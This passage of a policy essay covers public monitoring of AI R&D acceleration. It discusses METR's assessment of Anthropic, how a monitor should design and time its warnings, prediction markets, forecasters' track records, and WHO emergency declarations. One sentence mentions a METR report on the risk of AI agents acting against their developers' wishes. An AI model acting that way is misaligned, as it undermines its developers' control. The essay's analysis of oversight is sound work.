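An error range is more useful if people can relate it to their decisions. For Opus 4.6, the range from 5.3 to 66 hours covers about 3.6 doublings, or nearly eleven months of progress at METR's 89-day doubling time. A developer considering a six-month pause would learn more from the range in months than from the range in hours.

However, an error range prevents only some kinds of overreaction. Everyone in Morris and Shin's model knows exactly how noisy the public signal is, but they still give it too much weight because they expect others to rely on it. A publisher can reduce this problem by making the measure more precise or by adding evidence unlikely to have the same errors.

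Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. These measures don't use benchmark tasks, so their errors should be fairly independent of errors in time-horizon estimates. They rely on the company's own accounting, but Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

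Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two more charts with time horizons. One shows how human time converts into difficulty for AI, so readers can see where a longer horizon means little. The other shows each model's chance of success at every task length, including differences that a single 50% figure doesn't show.

METR's acceleration assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. Readers can't judge the hidden evidence, much of which METR considered open to several interpretations. But the table shows rivals which parts of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

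## Designing what a monitor announces, and when

A monitor is a body that measures acceleration and announces what it finds. It can release all its evidence, a single figure, or only a warning when the danger passes some limit. Developers may respond differently to each, even though the evidence is the same. Information design is the study of which disclosure rule a sender should commit to in order to influence what receivers do.

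### How often a monitor should warn

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The same numbers apply to a monitor that wants developers to slow down. Suppose developers think danger is 30% likely and will slow down only if it is at least 50% likely. Out of 100 situations, 30 are dangerous and 70 are safe. Developers never slow down if the monitor gives no warnings, and they slow down 30 times if it warns only when the danger is real.

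Now suppose the monitor warns in all 30 dangerous situations and also in 30 of the 70 safe ones. Developers who know this rule can work out that half the warnings are true, so a warning raises their estimate of the danger to exactly 50%, and they act 60 times out of 100. No rule can make them act more often, because their estimates must average 30% and so can be 50% or higher at most 60% of the time.

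This works only if the monitor can commit to its rule. A monitor that wants a slowdown would also like to warn in the other 40 safe situations. If nothing prevents this, developers will expect a warning every time, so they will still think danger is 30% likely when they hear one, and they will race. It would also be a problem if developers could check each warning before acting on it, because they would find that half were false and act only 30 times. If the monitor had not admitted beforehand that some warnings would be false, developers would also stop trusting the true ones.

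Even a monitor that keeps to its rule has good reasons to warn less often. Developers whose estimate of danger is exactly 50% are indifferent between acting and not acting, so on average the warnings do them no good and they have no reason to support the monitor. If they had started out thinking danger was 25% likely rather than 30%, a warning would raise their estimate to only 44% and they would ignore it. If the monitor instead gave false warnings in only one safe case out of seven, a warning would raise an initial estimate of 30% to 75%, and an initial estimate of 25% to 70%. Developers would act 40 times out of 100 instead of 60, but they would still respond to warnings if the monitor had somewhat misjudged their beliefs. This seems the better rule for AI, since nobody knows exactly how likely danger must be before a developer acts.

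### Why a verdict can coordinate developers better than a number

When several developers must act together, a warning also has to change what each expects the others to do. In the two-developer example, t is the value of the danger a developer avoids by slowing down. On private evidence alone, both slow down only when t is above 0.7. If t is 0.65 and a monitor publishes that exact figure, a joint slowdown becomes possible, but it is still an equilibrium for both to race.

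Suppose instead that the monitor announces only that t is above 0.6, and that private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, as before. If both developers trust the announcement, they will both slow down. They had kept racing because of a chain of doubt that started from very low readings, at which a rival was certain to race. The announcement rules out the low values of t behind those readings. The opposite chain, which starts from readings so high that a developer would slow down alone, remains and now extends to every lower reading. Announcing the exact figure of 0.65 would have broken both chains, because everyone would also know that t was too low for anyone to slow down alone.

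How low the monitor can set the cutoff depends on how good the developers' private evidence is:

| Standard deviation of private readings | Lowest cutoff at which the verdict makes both slow |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 |

A joint slowdown is stable only when t is above 0.4. So when private evidence is poor, a verdict can produce nearly every slowdown that would last. A verdict hardly helps when private evidence is very good, because each developer already knows the rough value of t.

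*Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016) studies this kind of announcement. In its model, people may attack a regime such as a currency peg, and a policymaker announces only whether the regime's strength is above a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, announcing that the regime is above it stops everyone from attacking, including people whose private evidence suggested the regime was weak. *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design* (Inostroza and Pavan) allows any public announcement and assumes that people will respond in the way the policymaker likes least. The best policy gets everyone to do the same thing but leaves them unsure about the exact facts and about what the others believe, and under certain conditions a pass-or-fail test is enough.

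A coarse verdict can rule out a joint slowdown that an exact figure would have left possible. If the monitor announces only that t is below 0.6, both developers will certainly race, even when t is 0.5. A detailed report is therefore better if developers have another way to agree to slow down, or if different levels of danger call for different responses. A verdict is better if developers would otherwise expect each other to race.

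Timing can prevent a different failure, in which developers have slowed down but each is tempted to resume because it fears that the others will. Basak and Zhou studied a similar fear in *Panics and Early Warnings*. In their model, the sender promises to issue an alert on a set date if the regime is going to fail whatever people do from then on. If people lose little by waiting for the alert, nobody has reason to attack before it, so a regime that could have survived does survive. For AI, a monitor could promise to report on a set date whether a slowdown was still holding. Developers could reasonably wait for that report only if it came before a rival could gain a decisive lead.

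### What bank stress tests achieved

Bank supervisors have tried this kind of announcement. A bank run is also a coordination problem, because lenders may withdraw their money only because they expect others to do so. In early 2009, when investors were unsure which banks were solvent, US supervisors estimated how much the 19 largest would lose in a deeper recession. They published the results for each bank in May and told ten banks to raise about $75 billion in total. The Treasury promised to provide capital if private investors would not. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, later called this stress test a turning point in the crisis.

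European supervisors had less success. In July 2010 they passed 84 of 91 banks, including Ireland's two largest, but Ireland needed an international rescue by November, largely because of its banks. In 2011 they passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which needed a rescue about three months later, and these failures left investors with little reason to trust a pass.

The US test is not clean evidence for coarse verdicts, because supervisors also published detailed loss estimates. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The Treasury's promise also mattered. Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, in *Runs versus Lemons*, argued that a government with enough money to support weak banks can risk a more revealing test. An AI monitor has no such backing. If it announces that acceleration is dangerous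 and nobody has planned a response, the announcement may only cause alarm, and a monitor that expects this may hesitate to make it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest equivalent for AI acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them.

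METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores on its AECI index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The ratio fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

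METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less confident in its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One researcher said staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The METR team was not unanimous about the doubling. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

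Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether the findings depended on it. The redacted material was most of METR's best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern because a monitor that helped every developer go faster would defeat its own purpose. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

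### What the August risk report left out

METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that its research had sped up considerably because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

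In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

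The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was a pass-or-fail verdict with a cutoff at two. It would have been equally accurate if the factor were 1.2 or 1.97, and readers could not tell which was closer to the actual figure. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But a company has an interest in which side of the cutoff it falls on, so rivals have good reason to want somebody else to apply the test.

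### What rivals and governments could infer

METR gave rivals information they couldn't have gotten from Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. METR's scores for internal models made that explanation much harder to believe.

It was less clear how productive Anthropic's researchers had become. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because labor is only one of the inputs to progress. After accounting for compute and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra's very uncertain estimate was a factor of about ten. The rule Kwa used for the eightfold rise in code would give only about 3.5 if compute were fixed. This difference would matter a great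 deal to a rival judging how soon Anthropic might automate its research, and the redacted evidence might have narrowed it.

Rivals could learn even less from the assessment about what anyone would do. No developer had promised to slow down if METR found a doubling, and a rival could just as easily have read the report as a reason to hurry. The finding had a practical meaning for only one company, Anthropic, because it bore on a threshold Anthropic had already set for itself. As Cotra explains, the company's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI the plausible cause. The policy applies if the company either observes this or expects it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on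 November 10, Anthropic said that it had, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Governments had to take much of the report on trust. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the material, but did not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

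In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors learn about each other mainly from public documents, so detailed publication creates common knowledge among them. Cotra wrote that people have tried private sharing between companies and found it very difficult. Published evidence also lets outside scientists judge whether an evaluator did good work. The models that favor coarse verdicts assume that everyone trusts the sender. A monitor could publish its evidence to earn that trust and still attach a simple verdict for developers to act on.

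### The people a monitor depends on

Much of METR's evidence came from employees, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain that source can be. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety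 concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs rules about its secrets, and an employee with good reasons for talking to an evaluator could still break them. But employees elsewhere can decide that talking to an evaluator is risky without knowing who was right. If the most worried employees are also the most careful about what they say, a monitor will hear too little about danger and may not realize it. A written agreement on who may speak to the monitor, and about what, would protect both the employees and the company.

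### What a monitor should settle in advance

Several of these disputes would have been easier to resolve if the parties had agreed on more beforehand. A monitor should choose its scale before it sees any results, including which models count and which earlier period to compare them with. METR's estimate was 1.9 with one set of models and 1.4 with another, and a monitor that chooses between two such figures afterward can be accused of picking the answer it wanted. The parties should also agree on the scope of the work in advance. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

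The trigger for a warning has to allow for measurement error. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling, but METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2, so people could disagree in good faith about whether the company had reached it. A monitor could instead promise to warn whenever it thinks a doubling is at least 70% likely. Developers would then know from the start that as many as three in ten of its warnings might be false.

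A fixed schedule keeps anyone from timing the news to suit themselves and keeps developers from reading too much into a silence. Reports also have to be frequent. METR's judgment about the July 15 models appeared 16 weeks after that date, and at double the old pace, 16 weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. The monitor should also be free to issue a warning between reports if the trigger is met.

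Every developer and government should get the verdict at the same moment, since a warning that reaches them one at a time doesn't become common knowledge. Some governments could also see the secret evidence in confidence, as Byrne requested. But if only one government sees it, the others may suspect that its companies are benefiting.

Handling secrets is the hardest of these choices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from the cases it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But that report was about the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, whereas measuring acceleration requires the kind of information about compute and training that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as commercially sensitive. A third party, accepted by both sides before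 the work begins, could rule on disputed redactions. The monitor would also have to guard what it learned. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a monitor holding several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target.

A monitor's funding affects whether people believe it. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.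 The last objection is the most serious. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, and more donations would not solve that. A monitor needs access that a company can't revoke over a finding it dislikes, which probably requires a contract or a law.

Finally, the monitor has to decide how to correct mistakes. It should announce a correction to everyone who received the original figure and keep the original available. If it changes its method, as METR did when it adopted a larger set of tasks in January, it should calculate the old results with both the old and new methods. It should also judge its warnings against the error rate it announced at the start, because one false warning does not mean that a monitor has failed if it said three in ten would be false.

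## Using forecasts and prediction markets as public signals

A monitor depends on developers for access, but anyone can ask a group of people how fast AI will progress and publish the combined answer. People can also trade in a prediction market, where contracts pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 40 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 55% likely expects to gain 15 cents by buying one. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price serves as a rough estimate of the event's probability.

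### Turning many judgments into one number

Suppose four forecasters put the chance that AI progress doubles in speed within a year at 1%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Their mean is about 23%. Another method is to convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert back:

pooled odds = (0.0101 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.143

Averaging the forecasts' log-odds gives a probability of 12.5%. This differs from the simple mean because log-odds give more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the most skeptical forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean hardly moves, but the log-odds figure drops to 7.4%. A developer that would slow down at 20% would act on the mean but not on the log-odds figure, so the publisher should choose the method before seeing the forecasts.

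Neither average is right if the forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose all four started at 50%, and each then found independent evidence that alone justifies 80%. Both averages are 80%, but the combined evidence justifies 99.6%. A market can in principle reach that figure. The first trader buys until the price reaches 80 cents, the second adds new evidence and pushes it to 94, and the other two take it to 98 and then above 99. But if all four had read the same METR chart, 80% would have been correct.

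Market prices can help developers and governments coordinate because they can all see a price at the same time and know that the others can too. Prices also change as news arrives, without waiting for a monitor's next report, and no company can redact them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* used a market price to judge the effect of the US government designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A contract tracking the company's expected value at its stock market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. *Mantic Monday* concluded that the designation had had no effect, partly because Anthropic seemed likely to win on appeal. But if so, the price reflected the likely reversal, and the designation could do much more harm if it stood.

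### Forecasts that change what they predict

People can make a forecast wrong by acting on it. Suppose the risk of a serious AI accident this year is 60% if developers keep racing and 30% if they slow down, and they have promised to slow down if a public forecast reaches 50%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they slow down and the true risk is 30%. If it is lower, they keep racing and the true risk is 60%. No forecast can be correct as long as they keep their promise.

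If developers slow down a third of the time when the forecast is exactly 50%, that forecast is correct. If the risk without a slowdown were 90%, a 50% forecast would also be correct if developers slowed down eight times out of nine. The forecast would stay at 50% no matter how much the risk without a slowdown rose.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) describes a similar problem for central banks that set policy using private forecasts of inflation. If a central bank strictly targets those forecasts, there is typically no equilibrium in which people's expectations are correct, and looser rules can allow several equilibria. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank needs its own model of the economy, however useful outside forecasts are.

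Developers could instead use the price as one piece of evidence, but they might still misread it. A price of 30 cents could mean that the risk is 30% and nobody will slow down, or that the risk would be 60% without a slowdown but traders expect one. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) describes the same ambiguity when a company's board decides whether to replace its chief executive. A middling share price may mean that the executive is adequate, or that the executive is bad and investors expect the board to act.

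Bond and colleagues show that a decision-maker needs good information of its own to use the price well. In the AI example, slowing down cuts a 50% risk by 25 percentage points. To always act when they should, developers need their own estimate of the risk to be accurate to within half of that reduction, or 12.5 points. Even if their estimate is somewhat more accurate than that, they may misread the market and act too often or too seldom. Committing in advance to a rule based on the price alone doesn't solve the problem. Bond and colleagues prove that any such rule gives the wrong action over a range of risks at least 25 points wide.

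A second market on whether the decision-maker will act does work in their model. If the accident contract costs 30 cents and the slowdown contract costs almost $1, the risk without a slowdown must be about 60%. If the slowdown contract instead costs almost nothing, the risk is about 30%. A decision-maker that sees both prices acts correctly, however poor its own information is. But outsiders must be able to observe and verify the slowdown, or nobody can settle the second contract.

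Traders may also withhold information because acting on it could lose them money. Someone who knows that the risk of an accident is 60% might buy accident contracts at 40 cents and push the price to 50, triggering a slowdown. If the slowdown cuts the risk to 30%, the contracts are then worth only 30 cents. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) found that the prospect of intervention makes informed investors reluctant to place large trades when conditions are bad, which is when their information would be most useful.

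### When the price makes its own prediction come true

A forecast of an accident can defeat itself by causing a slowdown. A forecast of a slowdown can do the reverse. In the model of Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, people trade an asset and then decide whether to attack a status quo, which for AI we can again take to be the race. Each trader has private evidence about the strength of the status quo, with a standard error of σ. The asset's price combines this evidence, but random changes in the asset's supply add noise. The price's standard error is

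σ_price = k × σ²

where k is larger when traders are more cautious or supply is more random. Halving the error in private evidence therefore cuts the price's error to a quarter, because better-informed traders bet more heavily on what they know. With k at 2, the results are:

| Error in private evidence | Error in price | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | One |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | One |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | Several |
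| 0.25 | 0.125 | Several |

In the global games described earlier, better private evidence helped produce a single switching threshold, provided that public information did not improve too. A market breaks this condition, because the price is public and its accuracy improves even faster than that of the private evidence. People can then use the price to predict one another, and whether they attack may depend on what they expect of each other. If the asset tracks the relevant facts only loosely, however, there can still be a single equilibrium when private evidence is very accurate. A contract on a benchmark score may be such an asset, since the score is only loosely related to danger.

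Angeletos and Werning also find that an asset whose payoff depends on the attack itself can have several possible prices. Something similar could happen with a contract on a slowdown. On October 10, 2026, the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). If rivals had taken 40% as a sign that Anthropic was serious and had prepared to join a pause, pausing would have become more attractive to Anthropic and the price should have risen. If the price had been 5%, rivals might have prepared to race, which might have made a pause unlikely enough for 5% to be about right.

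### Why conditional markets can mislead

A conditional market seems like a way to find out whether a slowdown would reduce the risk of an accident. One contract pays if there is an accident after a slowdown, and another pays if there is an accident without one. Traders get their money back on the first contract if there is no slowdown, and on the second if there is. The difference between the two prices looks like the slowdown's effect on the risk.

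It may be nothing of the kind. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that developers have some idea which it is:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk without a slowdown | 60% | 10% |
| Accident risk with a slowdown | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that developers slow down | 80% | 10% |

Slowing down halves the risk in both cases. But a slowdown is also a sign that AI is dangerous, so the correct price is about 27 cents for the contract with a slowdown and 19 cents for the one without. Someone who took the difference as the effect of slowing down would conclude that slowdowns cause accidents. Deciding by lottery whether to slow down would remove the bias, but developers and governments seem unlikely to agree to that.

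### Bets that nobody can collect

Nobody would be around to collect on a contract that pays if humans go extinct, so traders have no reason to buy it even if they think extinction is 20% likely. Lesser disasters cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a disaster is 20% likely and, if it happens, has a 50% chance of preventing the market from paying or making the money useless. A contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens is then worth about 11 cents to traders who care only about money they can spend. A low price may therefore reflect doubts about payment as well as confidence in AI.

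Interest rates might avoid this problem, since people who expect a catastrophe can change how much they save now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, expected growth and the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people instead expect 10% growth, or if they expect an 8% yearly chance of extinction.

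In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Several people have questioned how much we can learn from interest rates about whether people expect transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, people who expect AI to produce expensive new medical treatments might save more to pay for them. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, because their savings will matter if they are wrong.

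The evidence from bond markets is mixed too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) revisits a study by Andrews and Farboodi, which implied that AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term US Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points. The theory predicts a rise. The later paper replicates the fall, but finds that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. With open releases included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

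Even if interest rates did respond clearly to AI, they would be a poor signal for a slowdown. In the example, a rate of 11% could mean that people expect a boom or that they expect extinction, and developers should respond very differently to the two.

### Vague questions and thin markets

A prediction market contract on AI acceleration needs a rule for deciding who wins. METR's figure for Anthropic was 1.9 or 1.4 depending on which models it counted, so a contract on whether progress had sped up by at least half could have resolved to either yes or no.

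Contracts on a slowdown have similar problems. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* was a play-money copy of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, and stood at 12% at one point in 2025. The question required a company to announce, citing safety reasons, that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size. A pause of any length would have counted, even one day, but quietly halving training would not have.

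One solution is to let a panel decide the outcome, but people can misread that kind of forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, revised a report after readers found an error in how it treated such a question, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. If forecasters expect 30% of a panel to say that progress has been rapid, they don't necessarily think rapid progress is 30% likely. They could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 30% of the panel to say it was.

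Interested parties might also try to move the price. A developer that wants to keep racing could sell contracts on danger, and an investor betting against chipmakers could buy contracts on a pause. Better-informed traders can profit by correcting the price, but only if there are enough of them with enough money. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a question with wide appeal and a fairly clear answer, had attracted about $319,000 in trading by early November 2026. Traders then thought the most likely valuation was between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. A company worth that much could easily afford to lose the whole $319,000 on a misleading bet.

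Market forecasts can easily spread without this context. 24/7 Wall St. told investors that the 40% figure from the October market on an Anthropic pause was far too high to ignore, but it didn't report the amount traded or the rules for what counted as a pause.

### How forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters have sometimes badly underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. This was one of the most surprising results among 172 questions, so it can't show how accurate the forecasters were overall.

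A more recent forecast also soon looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

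The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, or about 20% without the assumption. For a developer deciding whether to slow down, that 20% chance may matter more than the median date.

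Pooling also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Most forecasts were also far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. If those leaders are right, a widely trusted median could reassure developers and governments just when they need to act. The panel may be right, but its record on near-term progress is a reason for caution.

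### Better questions to ask

Forecasts are easier to use when they concern something measurable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the original AI Futures Model used METR's coding time horizons to predict when AI would become so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People can dispute whether time horizons predict that point, but they can check a forecast of the time horizon itself within months. The share of research compute used for AI-designed experiments would be another good subject, if developers published it. Each forecasting question should name the exact version of the measure, since METR has changed its tasks before.

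Another approach is to ask what will happen if nobody slows down, and cancel the bets if somebody does. The forecast then doesn't have to allow for the response, but it still has the bias of a conditional market. In the earlier example, the correct price without a slowdown is 19 cents, although the average risk if nobody slowed down would be 35%. Asking about the next few weeks should reduce the bias, because developers would have less time to learn things traders don't know. A survey can avoid the bias by asking forecasters to imagine that developers can't slow down, but nobody could check the answers.

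Developers and governments can also use prices for smaller decisions. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, found that a government sometimes does best by committing to rely less on market prices, because relying on them too much makes them less informative. For AI, a sharp rise in a forecast could prompt a monitor to inspect a developer, and they could then decide whether to slow down based on what the monitor finds. The price would still reflect the possibility of a slowdown, but nobody would have to judge the danger from the price alone.

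## Declaring an emergency: lessons from health, famine and asteroid warnings

A forecast or a measurement of acceleration moves a little at a time, and no single movement tells developers that the time to slow down has come. A formal declaration can. Someone with recognized authority announces, on a particular date, that the evidence has crossed a line, and everyone learns this together. Health officials, famine analysts and astronomers have each built a system for making such announcements:

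| | Who decides | On what criteria | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Health emergency** | The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), advised by a committee | An extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a joint response | Recommendations that governments may ignore |
| **Famine** | Analysts, with a review by independent experts | Fixed rates of hunger, malnutrition and death | Nothing automatic, though aid often rises |
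| **Asteroid** | An international network of astronomers | A 1% chance of impact by an object wider than about 10 meters | A public notice and more observations |

### Health emergencies

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They allow WHO's director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an event is extraordinary, poses a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated response. The director-general convenes an emergency committee of outside experts and considers its advice but doesn't have to follow it. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's fifteen members were against it.

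These criteria leave a lot of room for judgment. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) found that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently.

The main problem in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which eventually killed more than 11,000 people, was delay. Laboratories identified the virus in Guinea in March, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not convene its committee until August 6, and it declared an emergency on August 8, when countries had reported 932 deaths. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents showing that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

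The committee on COVID-19 met much sooner, on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split roughly in half. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, and the committee asked WHO to consider adding an intermediate level of alert. When the committee met again a week later, nearly all its members agreed, and Tedros declared an emergency on January 30. By then, confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818. The week's delay probably mattered less than governments' inaction afterward. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen and saw one another waiting too.

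Governments that respond to a declaration don't necessarily do what WHO recommends. During the Ebola epidemic, WHO advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2017) found in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded its advice, 43 of them by refusing entry to foreigners who had recently been in an affected country. Catherine Worsnop (2017) argued in *Provoking Barriers* that the declaration itself may have encouraged such measures. In 2020 the United States barred most foreigners arriving from China one day after WHO declared an emergency and advised against travel restrictions.

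A declaration about AI acceleration could lead governments to protect themselves, for example by banning exports or starting crash programs of their own, instead of slowing down together. If the country or company that reports the danger is the first to suffer for it, others will be slower to report.

WHO's member states have since added an alert level at the top of the scale, although the COVID-19 committee had wanted one in the middle. Since September 19, 2025, WHO has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as its new highest level. To qualify, an outbreak must already be an international emergency and need a stronger international response. It must also have spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and caused serious social and economic disruption, or be likely to do so. The change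 gives "pandemic" a legal meaning, which it lacked when WHO applied the word to COVID-19 on March 11, 2020. Many governments still took that more seriously than the formal emergency declaration six weeks earlier.

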